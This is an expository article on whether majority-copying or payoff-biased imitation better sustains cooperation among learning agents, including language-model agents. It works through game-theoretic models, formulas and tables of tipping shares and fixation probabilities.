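# Majority-copying and payoff-biased imitation: which better sustains cooperation among learning AI agents

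## The cooperation problem and the two ways of copying

Conformist copying and payoff-biased imitation are two rules an agent can use to revise its behaviour after watching other agents. Under conformist copying, the agent adopts the more common behaviour with a probability greater than that behaviour's share among the agents it observes. Under payoff-biased imitation, the probability that it copies another agent rises with how much more that agent earns than it does. Anthropologists, biologists and physicists developed both rules as models of how behaviour spreads among people and animals. Computer scientists have recently begun to study how copying affects populations of AI systems.

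The choice of copying rule matters most in a social dilemma, where each agent earns more by defecting but all earn more if all cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AI assistants could face. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) Many assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that can handle a limited number of requests. An assistant that sends requests aggressively gets more done for its own user, but when too many do so, the service slows for all of them. The assistants are anonymous, have no channel for agreeing on limits, and act too fast for their users to approve each step. The users do control the general instructions and can copy them from one another, so whether restraint lasts depends partly on whom they copy.

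### Four small games

Game theorists often model such situations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. If only one agent defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever the other does, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators would.

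The donation game specifies how much a cooperator gives up, c, and how much the other agent gains, b, where b is larger than c. If c is 1 and b is 2, adding 2 to every payoff gives exactly the prisoner's dilemma above, so the two games pose the same problem. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language models play a version in which the donor chose how much to give up and the recipient received twice that amount. Each model started with 10 units and met a random partner in each round.

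| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Donation game (c = 1, b = 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Coordination game (stag hunt) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions are doubled and split equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. In a group of four, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. A single defector earns 2.5, while the three contributors earn 1.5 each. The temptation to defect grows with group size, because a contributed unit returns half a unit to its contributor in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64.

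A coordination game differs in that the better choice depends on what the others do. The stag hunt in the table rearranges the four numbers of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earns more against a cooperator and defecting earns more against a defector. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up more than half. One half is therefore the tipping share, above which cooperation grows and below which it shrinks. The stag hunt is not strictly a social dilemma, since defection does not always earn more, but it matters here because conformity gives any game something of this structure. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, model conformity as a coordination game in which each behaviour earns in proportion to how common it is.

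### Copying the majority

Conformity is defined relative to unbiased copying, in which an agent copies a randomly chosen agent, so each behaviour keeps its share on average. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, give the example of a behaviour that 60% of a population shows. Under unbiased copying, 60% of the next generation will show it too, while under conformist copying 65% might.

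Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the rule its standard mathematical form in 1985, and Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 5* derives it step by step. Each learner observes three agents picked at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three cooperate, the learner cooperates, and if none does, it defects. If two cooperate, it cooperates with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of conformity. At D = 0, the learner's probability of cooperating equals the share of cooperators in its sample, which is unbiased copying. At D = 1, it always copies the majority.

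Now let p be the share of cooperators in the population. A sample contains three cooperators with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1−p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1−p)². Multiplying each of these by the matching chance of cooperating and adding up gives the share of cooperators in the next generation:

p' = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1)

The factor 2p−1 is positive when cooperators are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority, so conformity drives the population away from an even split. With D = 1, a share of 60% grows to 64.8% and then to about 72%, while a share of 40% falls to 35.2%. The share stops changing only at 0, one half and 1, and the slightest disturbance moves the population away from one half. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) proved in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* that, with more than two behaviours and any positive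 D, the behaviour that starts out as the single most common also takes over.

The formula for conformist copying does not include payoffs, and it stays the same if the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Conformist copying therefore protects whichever behavior is common, whether that is cooperation or defection.

Many writers use "conformity" loosely, for any case in which individuals end up doing what most others do. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, object that random copying also produces that outcome. In the strict sense, an agent that sees 60% of others cooperate is conformist only if it cooperates with a probability above 60%. Even a small excess can decide the outcome. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses another formula, which raises each behaviour's share to a power f before comparing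 the two. Copying is unbiased when f = 1, but even f = 1.1 eventually brings the more common behaviour to fixation, meaning that every agent in the population has it.

This excess is hard to detect. Conformist copying produces an S-shaped curve when the chance of adopting a behaviour is plotted against how common it is, but other processes can produce a similar curve. Acerbi and colleagues simulated agents with no conformist tendency and got curves that fitted an S better than a straight line in two cases: when everyone copied from a small fixed subgroup, and when everyone preferred one of the two behaviours. Denton and colleagues report that a later team reran the simulations under different and possibly more realistic assumptions. The S-shape then disappeared for preferences and remained only weakly, in some conditions, for subgroups. This weakens the objection to treating an S-shape as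 evidence of conformity, but experimenters still need a control that shows what the agents choose when they see nobody else's choice.

### Copying the successful

The usual formula for payoff-biased imitation is the Fermi rule, which takes its name and shape from a distribution in statistical physics. An agent picks another at random, compares earnings, and copies the other's behaviour with probability

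1/(1 + exp((own payoff − other's payoff)/K))

If both agents earn the same, the learner copies the other with probability one half. The smaller K is, the more a difference in earnings affects this probability. If the other agent earns 1 more, the learner copies it 73% of the time when K is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when K is 0.1. When K is very large, the probability stays near one half whatever the payoffs, and the population drifts as it would under unbiased copying. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) interprets K as uncertainty. Agents misjudge earnings or lack information, so they occasionally copy someone who is doing worse.

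Conformists need to see only what others do, but payoff-biased imitators must also see what others earn. Molleman and colleagues point out that newcomers to a population often cannot see this. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) explains that conformity filters out noise by giving little weight to rare behaviours, even useful innovations, while copying the successful assumes that their behaviour caused their success. In a social dilemma that assumption is often correct, which is a problem for cooperation because defection raises the defector's earnings at the expense of the agents around it.

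### One decision on a grid

The two rules can differ greatly in a single decision. Szolnoki and Perc place agents on a square grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. In their main game, mutual cooperation pays 1, a defector that meets a cooperator earns a larger amount called the temptation, and every other outcome pays 0. In this example, the temptation is 1.4 and K is 0.1. A cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, whose own four neighbours all cooperate.

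Szolnoki and Perc keep the Fermi formula for an agent that follows the majority, but replace the difference in payoffs with the number of neighbours that behave as the agent does minus half the total number of neighbours. Here, three of the cooperator's four neighbours also cooperate, so the value is 3 − 2 = 1. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + exp(1/0.1)), or about one in 22,000, so the agent almost certainly keeps cooperating.

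Under the payoff rule, the cooperator earns 3 from its three cooperating neighbours, and the defector earns 4 × 1.4 = 5.6. The cooperator samples the defector one time in four, and then switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−26)), which is within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. The other three times, it samples another cooperator and nothing changes.

Unbiased copying would also convert this cooperator one time in four. Payoffs make a difference when the defector's turn comes. Its four neighbours all cooperate, so it would certainly switch to cooperation under unbiased copying and almost certainly under the majority rule. Under the payoff rule it almost never switches, because it earns 5.6 and none of its neighbours can earn more than 3. Others can therefore continue to copy its defection.

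The example favors the majority rule because cooperators are in the majority there. A lone cooperator among four defectors switches to defection under either rule. The payoff rule can also support cooperation on a grid. A defector bordering the straight edge of a large block of cooperators touches only one of them and earns 1.4, while that cooperator earns 3, so the defector switches if it samples that cooperator. This is the basis of network reciprocity, in which cooperators survive in clusters because they mostly meet one another.

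### Which AI agents learn from their neighbours

The phrase covers four quite different things, and a result about one need not hold for another.

The simplest agents are programs with a fixed copying rule. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, analyse a population that includes imitators, who switch to whatever the highest earner is doing, and "conformists", who choose a behaviour once its share in the population reaches a personal threshold. They proved that the lasting fluctuations seen in small populations of this kind shrink towards zero as the population grows. The result applies to any agents that follow these rules, but it leaves open whether a given AI system does. These "conformists" also differ from conformist copiers in Boyd and Richerson's sense. Their thresholds can lie well below one half,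 so they may join a minority, and they choose a behaviour because it gives them a higher payoff once enough others have adopted it.

Reinforcement learners are programs that learn to repeat rewarded actions, and they need not copy anyone. A neighbour affects such a program by changing the rewards its actions earn. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) similarly distinguishes "extrinsic" rules, under which agents respond to the payoffs of others, from "intrinsic" ones, under which an agent compares its present payoff with a target level or with what it would have earned by acting differently. The distinction matters most when agents differ, because a behaviour that earns one agent a high payoff may earn a low one for an agent that copies it.

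Language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model, can read what the others did. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six such agents play a ten-round game and included every player's past contributions in the prompt each round. These models have no programmed copying rule, so researchers have to infer from behaviour whether they follow the majority, the top earner or neither. *When groups attract* (2026) had six families of models judge three imitation rules, and on average they favoured the one that combines information about groups and individuals. But asking models is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour, because several of those that Huynh and colleagues tested correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher payoff and still contributed much as before.

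In the remaining case, the users learn. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each of whom picks a language model and gives it either a selfish or a collective attitude. Users compare results with a random peer and copy that peer's model and attitude according to the Fermi rule. With K = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, even the largest possible payoff gap leads to copying only about 73% of the time. The peer's actual strategy stays hidden, as it would for most people who use an assistant. Vallinder and Hughes build selection into the experiment by keeping the higher-earning half of the agents for the next generation and passing their strategies down to the newcomers. In both designs, success determines which models or strategies remain in use, and no model has to change its behaviour by watching a neighbour.

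### What counts as sustaining cooperation

Claims that a rule "sustains" cooperation can conflict simply because their authors mean different things by it.

One meaning is that cooperation spreads when rare. As Foster and colleagues note, if behaviour made no difference to copying, a single cooperator's behaviour would reach fixation among N agents with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation in this sense if the probability is higher than that. For the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with 20 agents that all play one another and K at 100, so that payoffs have little influence on copying, the formula of Traulsen and colleagues gives a probability of about 0.4%, compared with 5% by chance. Conformist copying doesn't help a rare cooperator either, since it works against any rare behaviour.

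Sustaining cooperation can also mean that it survives once it is common. In this sense, a mostly cooperative population must withstand a few defectors, and the relevant measure is the tipping share, the share of cooperators above which cooperation persists. Molleman and colleagues show that enough conformity can make cooperation stable even though defectors earn more. This is an advantage over payoff-biased imitation alone, but it does not explain how cooperation became common.

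The remaining meaning is total welfare, what all agents earn together. Willis and colleagues measure it on a scale from 0, the lowest total the game allows, to 1, the highest. In their public goods game, each extra contributor raises the total. In their collective-risk game, where a group averts a disaster only if enough members pay for prevention, an extra contributor can lower it. Suppose at least two of four players must contribute. Everyone receives 2 if they succeed, and each player who does not contribute keeps an additional 1 either way. Two contributors bring the group a total of 10, while four bring it only 8. A lone contributor leaves the group with 3, less than the 4 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Huynh and colleagues saw this kind of waste when they set the risk of disaster to zero. Four of their five models kept paying into the common pool, although the money could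 no longer protect anyone.

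## What each rule does when everyone can meet everyone

In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners on average, so an agent's payoff depends only on its own behaviour and the overall share of cooperators. Few real populations are well mixed, but this case can be solved with algebra, and it separates the effect of the copying rule from the effect of who meets whom.

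### Copying success in a single game

Take the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, and let p be the share of cooperators. Everyone meets a cooperator with probability p, so everyone receives pb on average. Cooperators also pay c:

average payoff of a cooperator = pb − c

average payoff of a defector = pb

Defectors earn c more than cooperators, whatever p is. The benefit b drops out of the difference because it goes to whoever the partner is. The public goods game works the same way if agents form groups at random. With groups of m players and contributions multiplied by r, a defector's advantage is 1 − r/m at every p.

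The share of cooperators can change only when a learner compares itself with an agent that behaves differently. The chance that a cooperator looks at a defector is p(1−p), and the chance that a defector looks at a cooperator is the same. The direction of change therefore depends only on which of the two is more likely to copy. Under the Fermi rule, the cooperator copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c/K)) and the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(c/K)). Subtracting the first from the second gives

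rate of change of p = −p(1−p)·tanh(c/2K)

Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The rate is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the cooperators die out from any starting share in that range. If c and K are both 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 1% after each agent has had about 20 chances to revise its behaviour.

This outcome does not depend on the exact shape of the Fermi rule. If agents copy with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, the rate becomes −c·p(1−p), which is a case of the replicator equation. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive that equation as the large-population limit of several kinds of imitation and reproduction. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) also notes that the choice among such rules generally does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population.

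Chance matters more in small populations, but here it rarely rescues cooperation. With N agents, the payoff gap is slightly larger, c + b/(N−1), because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so meets one cooperator fewer than a defector does. Calling this gap g, Traulsen and Hauert give the exact probability that i cooperators reach fixation under the Fermi rule:

(exp(gi/K) − 1)/(exp(gN/K) − 1)

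If 20 agents compare average payoffs per game, with b = 2 and c = K = 1, a lone defector among 19 cooperators takes over about 67% of the time, while a lone cooperator among 19 defectors takes over about once in two billion attempts.

### When the same partners meet again

So far we have assumed that cooperators give to everyone. If two agents play many rounds together, a cooperator can stop giving to a partner that does not give back. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat receives b in the first round and nothing afterwards.

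| Average payoff per round | Formula | With b = 2, c = 1, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | b − c | 1 |
| Always defect against tit-for-tat | (1−δ)b | 0.2 |
| Tit-for-tat against always defect | −(1−δ)c | −0.1 |
| Always defect against always defect | 0 | 0 |

If nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, a defector does worse than the others as long as b − c is larger than (1−δ)b, which simplifies to δ > c/b. Payoff-biased imitation then protects cooperation, because the defector is the one with a reason to copy. If nearly everyone defects, tit-for-tat does worse, since it wastes c in the first round. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, and its tipping share is

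(1−δ)c/(δ(b−c))

With the numbers in the table, where a game lasts ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat players out-earn defectors once they make up more than 11% of agents. Copying successful agents then spreads cooperation.

Reciprocity can also help cooperation start. Traulsen and Hauert explain the one-third rule, which says that in a large population where payoffs influence copying only weakly, a single newcomer has a better-than-neutral chance of taking over if its tipping share is below one third. For b = 2 and c = 1, tit-for-tat meets this condition when games last more than four rounds on average. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 agents in which a lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013. The neutral chance is 0.01, so the advantage is small.

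Cooperation that rests on reciprocity still tends to collapse eventually. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, add a third strategy, which always cooperates. In a population of tit-for-tat players, it earns the same as they do, so its share drifts by chance. If its share grows large enough, defectors can exploit enough of these cooperators to out-earn everyone else and spread. Mistakes speed this up because two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long exchange of retaliation after one defects by accident, and agents that always cooperate then do better than tit-for-tat.

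In the simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, more than 80% of the transitions between strategies in populations above 500 were indirect invasions, in which a harmless new strategy makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. The outcome of payoff-biased imitation in repeated games is therefore better described by how much of the time a population cooperates than by a final state.

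*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) estimated that figure for agents that copy by the Fermi rule. The agents could use any strategy that responds to the partner's last move, including generous versions of tit-for-tat, which forgive a defection with probability q. If agents compare average payoffs over all their games, a generous population can resist defectors if q is below 1 − c/(δb). Cooperation averaged 52% when b was three times c and 98% when b was ten times c.

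Cooperation fell to 37% and 51% when agents compared only what each had earned in its last round. In that round, a generous cooperator among others like it earned b − c, while a lone defector earned b if its partner cooperated and nothing otherwise. If payoffs strongly influence copying, only the order of these payoffs matters, so raising b no longer helps much. In the high-benefit case, it took an average of 798 newcomers to displace a population of defectors, compared with 159 when agents knew average payoffs. Remembering two or three recent interactions was enough to bring cooperation back close to the higher figures. Payoff-biased imitation thus sustains reciprocity best when agents judge success over more than one round.

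Estimates like these also depend on which strategies the modeller allows. García and Traulsen compare the three strategies above with the full set of strategies that respond to the partner's last move. They find that the small set, which has two ways to cooperate and only one way to defect, somewhat overstates cooperation.

Some papers describe tit-for-tat as conformity because it matches what the partner did. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) does so and concludes that conformity generally promotes cooperation. In its model, however, agents match others only while playing, and payoffs decide which strategies spread. This matching is closer to conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates more when others cooperated in the previous round. The result supports payoff-biased imitation among reciprocators and does not apply to agents that choose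 their strategy by following the majority.

In the same model, reciprocity weakens as groups get larger. In a repeated public goods game, each player contributes what the others contributed on average in the previous round. Dong and colleagues prove that a population of such players can keep out every less cooperative strategy only if the expected number of rounds exceeds (m² − 2m + r)/((r−1)m), where m is the group size and r is the factor by which contributions are multiplied. With r = 2, a group of four needs more than 2.5 rounds and a group of 64 needs more than 62. One defector among 64 lowers the average only slightly, so the others need many rounds to cut their contributions enough to make defection unprofitable.

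### Adding conformity to the payoff rule

In the single game, copying success alone eliminates cooperation. Molleman and colleagues instead have every agent follow the majority in the same fraction γ (gamma) of its copying decisions and use payoff-biased imitation in the rest. In their coordination game, cooperation earns a bonus of sp and defection a bonus of s(1−p), where s is the strength of conformity.

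Payoffs count with weight 1−γ and the bonus with weight γ. In the donation game, the combined advantage of cooperating over defecting is

γs(2p−1) − (1−γ)c

The first term is the pull of the majority, which favours cooperation when p is above one half. The second is the cost of cooperating, and it always favours defection. Cooperation can be stable only if the advantage is positive when everyone cooperates. Setting p = 1 gives γs > (1−γ)c, or

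γ > c/(c+s)

If γ passes this threshold, the tipping share is the value of p at which the advantage is zero:

tipping share = 1/2 + (1−γ)c/(2γs)

With c = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1/0.3, or one third.

| Share of conformist decisions (γ) | Tipping share for cooperation |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | None: defection always spreads |
| 0.4 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | about 56% |
| 1 | 50% |

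At γ = 0.5, when 80% of agents cooperate, the pull of the majority is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. This just exceeds the weighted cost of 0.05, so cooperation grows. When 70% cooperate, the pull is only 0.04, and cooperation shrinks despite the clear majority. Agents follow that majority in half of their decisions, but the effect of the other half is larger.

The second term in the formula is never negative, so the tipping share never falls below one half, however strong conformity becomes. Conformity can therefore maintain cooperation that is already common, but it cannot start it. Defection is stable at every γ. At γ = 0.5, a population of defectors returns to defection even if 70% of its members switch to cooperation, whereas cooperation collapses in a population of cooperators once more than 25% defect. The remaining payoff-biased decisions cause this asymmetry.

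Molleman and colleagues introduced the bonus as an aid to intuition and cautioned that real conformity might not behave like a coordination game. The three-agent rule described earlier, however, behaves exactly like one. It changes the share of cooperators by D·p(1−p)(2p−1), and putting the bonus into the replicator equation gives the same expression with s in place of D. The threshold and tipping share therefore also hold for learners that follow the three-agent rule in a fraction γ of their decisions and otherwise copy in proportion to payoff differences.

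*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* later uses the same device, giving people extra utility in proportion to how many of their partners share their view. There the bonus represents the comfort of agreeing with others, so it counts towards people's well-being. In a copying rule, the bonus is only used to calculate which behaviour spreads and doesn't make anyone better off.

The software library *DyPy* (2020) lets users choose how the bonus depends on a behaviour's share. In its example simulation, cooperation arises as conformity gets stronger. The limit above still applies if the bonus is proportional to the share and the game is a social dilemma, so cooperation can then take over only if its share starts above the tipping share or gets there by chance.

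### Thirty agents and the role of chance

Chance could matter a great deal in a small group, so Molleman and colleagues also built a model of 30 agents that does not rely on the bonus. At each step, two random agents meet, and if they behave differently, one may copy the other. With probability 1−γ the decision depends on the difference in their payoffs, and with probability γ it depends on the difference in how common their behaviours are. In both cases, the S-shaped Fermi formula gives the chance of copying. The game is a somewhat harsher dilemma. Two cooperators get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

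The baseline is a population that copies at random, where a behaviour's chance of reaching fixation equals its starting share. With γ = 0, cooperation was less likely to reach fixation than under random copying, whatever its starting share. As γ rose to 0.25 and then 0.5, the curve of fixation chance against starting share became more S-shaped, rising steeply once cooperators were common. Traulsen and Hauert's general formula, applied to the model's settings, gives the following fixation chances.

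| Cooperators at the start (of 30) | Random copying | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.005% | 0.008% | 0.002% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 24 | 80% | 12% | 60% | 94% |
| 27 | 90% | 33% | 82% | 99% |

When agents copy only success, even 27 cooperators out of 30 usually lose. If half of the decisions are conformist, 24 cooperators almost always win, and cooperation beats the neutral line from 19 cooperators upwards. At γ = 0.25, cooperation stays below that line whatever the starting number of cooperators, although conformity already improves the odds a great deal. Part of that improvement comes from making fewer decisions depend on payoffs.

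Conformity cannot start cooperation. In the first row, a lone cooperator has less than one chance in 10,000 in all three cases, and its chance is lowest when conformity is strongest. This matters when cooperation has to spread from group to group, as in the same paper's third model.

These numbers assume much stronger conformity than the worked example above. Molleman (2014), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, shows that s corresponds to sensitivity to frequency divided by sensitivity to payoff. That ratio is 2 in the 30-agent model, compared with 0.2 in the worked example, so cooperation becomes stable once about a fifth of decisions are conformist. If s were 0.2, this harsher dilemma would require two thirds of decisions to be conformist.

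Conformity also makes populations settle on one behaviour faster. Molleman and colleagues measured this in a game where payoffs keep both behaviours in the population, starting from ten cooperators out of 30 and with equal sensitivity to payoffs and frequencies. By their formulas, the group needs about 1,800 updating steps on average to reach fixation if all decisions depend on payoffs, about 1,100 if copying is random, and about 270 if all decisions are conformist. This speed helps only if the group settles on the better behaviour, and in this example conformity usually leads to defection because cooperators start as the minority.

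### Coordination games

In a coordination game, payoffs alone give each behaviour a tipping share. Molleman and colleagues show that conformity moves this share towards one half and changes little else. In the stag hunt described earlier, the tipping share is already one half, so conformity does not move it.

Whether the shift helps depends on whether the tipping share started above or below one half. If a cooperator that meets a defector in that stag hunt received 0 instead of 1, cooperation would need a share of two thirds to grow, and conformity would lower the requirement. In the paper's example, conformity raises it. One behaviour yields 1 when everyone adopts it, and the other yields only 0.2. The better behaviour takes over from any share above one third under payoff-biased imitation, but it needs 40% if half of the decisions are conformist and s is 0.2.

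The repeated donation game is also a coordination game, and there the shift makes it harder for cooperation to spread. With c = 0.1, b = s = 0.2 and an average of ten rounds, tit-for-tat needs only 11% of the population to spread by payoffs alone, but about 43% if half of the decisions are conformist. In the single game, the same amount of conformity made cooperation possible, with a tipping share of 75%. In a well-mixed population, conformity helps cooperators when payoffs are against them and mostly hinders them when payoffs would have helped them spread.

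Conformist copying might still help reciprocity in one way. Agents that always cooperate are rare when they first appear among tit-for-tat players, so conformist copying would tend to keep them from spreading. That would make the population less likely to drift toward unconditional cooperation, which lets defectors in. But this works only if learners can tell the two strategies apart, and the strategies look the same when everyone cooperates.

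### Snowdrift games

In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Whichever behaviour is rarer among drivers therefore has the higher payoff. Molleman and colleagues call this an evasion game. In their example, two cooperators get 0.6 each and two defectors get nothing, while a cooperator that meets a defector gets 0.2 and the defector gets 1.

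Payoff-biased imitation no longer eliminates cooperation here. Cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff when one third of the agents cooperate. Defectors earn more above that share and cooperators earn more below it, so the population returns to one third after a disturbance. Chance will eventually remove one of the behaviours from a finite population, but Traulsen and Hauert point out that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size. The mixture is therefore effectively permanent in a large population.

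Conformity works against such a mixture because it penalises whatever is rare. With s at 0.2, the formula of Molleman and colleagues gives three ranges:

| Share of conformist decisions (γ) | Outcome in the snowdrift example |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | Stable mixture, with cooperators falling from 33% to 0% |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Everyone defects, whatever the starting share |
| Above 2/3 | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |

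Moderate conformity is therefore worse for cooperation than none. At γ = 0.4, the stable share of cooperators is 20%, and at γ = 0.5 or higher, a population that would otherwise have kept some cooperators can lose them all. Only strong conformity makes full cooperation stable, and the population reaches it only if it starts with a large majority of cooperators, for example more than 60% at γ = 0.8.

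Agents in this game earn an average of 1/3 in the mixture that payoffs alone would maintain, 0.6 if everyone cooperates, and 0 if everyone defects. Conformity can therefore nearly double the population's average payoff or reduce it to zero.

### Agents that each follow one rule

These results all assume that every agent switches between the two rules in the same proportion. Molleman and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how they learn, and suggest that both behaviours could then persist in a snowdrift game. If the conformists all settle on one behaviour, the agents that copy success can take up the other, which pays more because it is rare.

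Something similar can happen in a social dilemma. Suppose a fraction γ of the agents always follow the majority and the rest copy only agents that earn more than they do. In a single donation game, the payoff copiers all end up defecting, but the conformists keep cooperating if they all start as cooperators, can see the whole population and make up more than half of it. This mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts whatever the cost c. When every agent mixed the two rules, by contrast, cooperation either took over or disappeared, depending partly on c.

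The mixture is more fragile if the conformists see only a few others. If each observes three random agents and copies the majority, some will see two or three defectors by chance and switch to defecting. The share of cooperators, p, holds steady only if p(3−2p) equals 1/γ, where γ is the share of conformists. The left side is at most 9/8, so cooperation survives only if at least eight ninths of the agents are conformists.

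Aghaeeyan and Ramazi analyse populations that are divided in a similar way, and whose agents may also value the same outcomes differently. As the population grows very large, the shares can settle at any point in a continuous range. The final shares can therefore depend on the starting shares, even when some agents care only about success.

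## Punishment and competition between groups

In a single well-mixed population, conformity keeps a costly behaviour common only if agents follow the majority in a large share of their decisions. Anthropologists who credit conformity with much of human cooperation assume that people also punish defectors and that groups compete. Punishment reduces the amount of conformity needed to sustain cooperation, and competition between groups allows cooperation to spread.

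### Punishing those who fail to punish

Punishment can make defection unprofitable, but it also lowers the punisher's own payoff. An agent that cooperates and leaves the punishing to others therefore earns more than a punisher. If agents copy those with higher payoffs, these second-order free riders spread, and defectors return once too few punishers remain. Punishing the free riders as well leads to the same problem, because whoever punishes them also lowers their own payoff.

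In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue that a little conformity can stop this regress. In their model, a group of N agents plays a public goods game (stage 0), followed by several stages of punishment. At stage 1, agents can punish those who defected. At stage 2, they can punish those who failed to punish at stage 1, and so on. A separate trait governs each stage, so an agent may cooperate without punishing. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by φ and the target's by a larger amount, ρ. An agent that intends to cooperate or punish mistakenly fails to do so with probability e.

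Let p be the share of agents with the cooperative or punishing trait at some stage. After each round of play, copying changes p by

p(1−p)·[γ(2p−1) − (1−γ)L]

As before, γ is the weight of conformity. L is the trait's payoff disadvantage divided by the largest payoff difference the game allows. When nearly everyone has the trait, it stays common if γ is larger than L/(1+L).

Without punishment, the largest possible difference is the cost of cooperating. L is then 1, and γ must exceed one half. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible because no useful innovation could displace a common habit if people conformed that strongly.

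If everyone intends to cooperate and to punish defectors, agents punish only accidental defections. With 20 agents and a 1% error rate, there are 0.2 accidental defections per round, so a punisher loses 0.2 on average if φ is 1. If ρ is 2, an agent that all 20 punished would lose 40. L is therefore 0.2/40, or 0.005, and conformity needs a weight of only about 0.5%.

Stage 2 matters only if someone defects by mistake and someone else then fails by mistake to punish. Every further stage requires one more mistake, so the expected cost keeps shrinking by a factor of about Ne, here 0.2. The minimum weight of conformity at the last stage, i, is approximately

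(eφ/ρ)·(Ne)^(i−1)

| Last stage | Behaviour that conformity must protect | Expected cost per round | Minimum weight of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperating, with no punishment | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | Punishing defectors | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 2 | Punishing those who did not punish defectors | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Punishing those who failed to punish at stage 2 | 0.008 | 0.02% |

(The cost of cooperating is 3 in this example.)

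However weak conformity is, it therefore outweighs the cost of punishing at some stage. Conformity is needed only at that last stage, because payoff-biased imitation then stabilises the earlier ones. If punishment at stage 3 is secure, an agent that fails to punish at stage 2 saves 0.04 but risks losing up to 40, so agents that copy success will punish at stage 2. The same reasoning then applies to stage 1, and finally to cooperation itself.

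If punishment is too mild to cover the whole cost of cooperating, conformity has to make up the difference. Henrich and Boyd's formula gives a minimum weight on conformity of one third when punishment by the whole group offsets half that cost. They suggest that mild punishment and conformity together could explain why people vote, wait in line and pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify.

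The very small percentages in the table partly reflect how the model scales payoffs. Imitators hardly react to a loss of 0.2 because the model scales it relative to a possible loss of 40. If they reacted to payoff differences on the fixed scale used in the previous section, with s at 0.2, the thresholds for stages 1 to 3 would be 50%, 17% and 4%. These thresholds still fall towards zero, but weak conformity would need more stages of punishment.

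Mistakes must also be rare relative to group size. In a group of 200 with the same 1% error rate, someone defects by accident in 87% of rounds, so punishing at each stage lowers payoffs nearly as much as at the stage before. A group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also just as stable as the cooperative one, so the argument explains how enforcement lasts once it is common, but not how it becomes common.

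### Whether conformity itself evolves

Henrich and Boyd treat conformity as a habit people have because it usually helps them learn, with enforcement as a side effect. In *When in Rome, do as the Romans do*, Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn (2007) ask whether natural selection could favour conformity if cooperative dilemmas were the only problem people faced.

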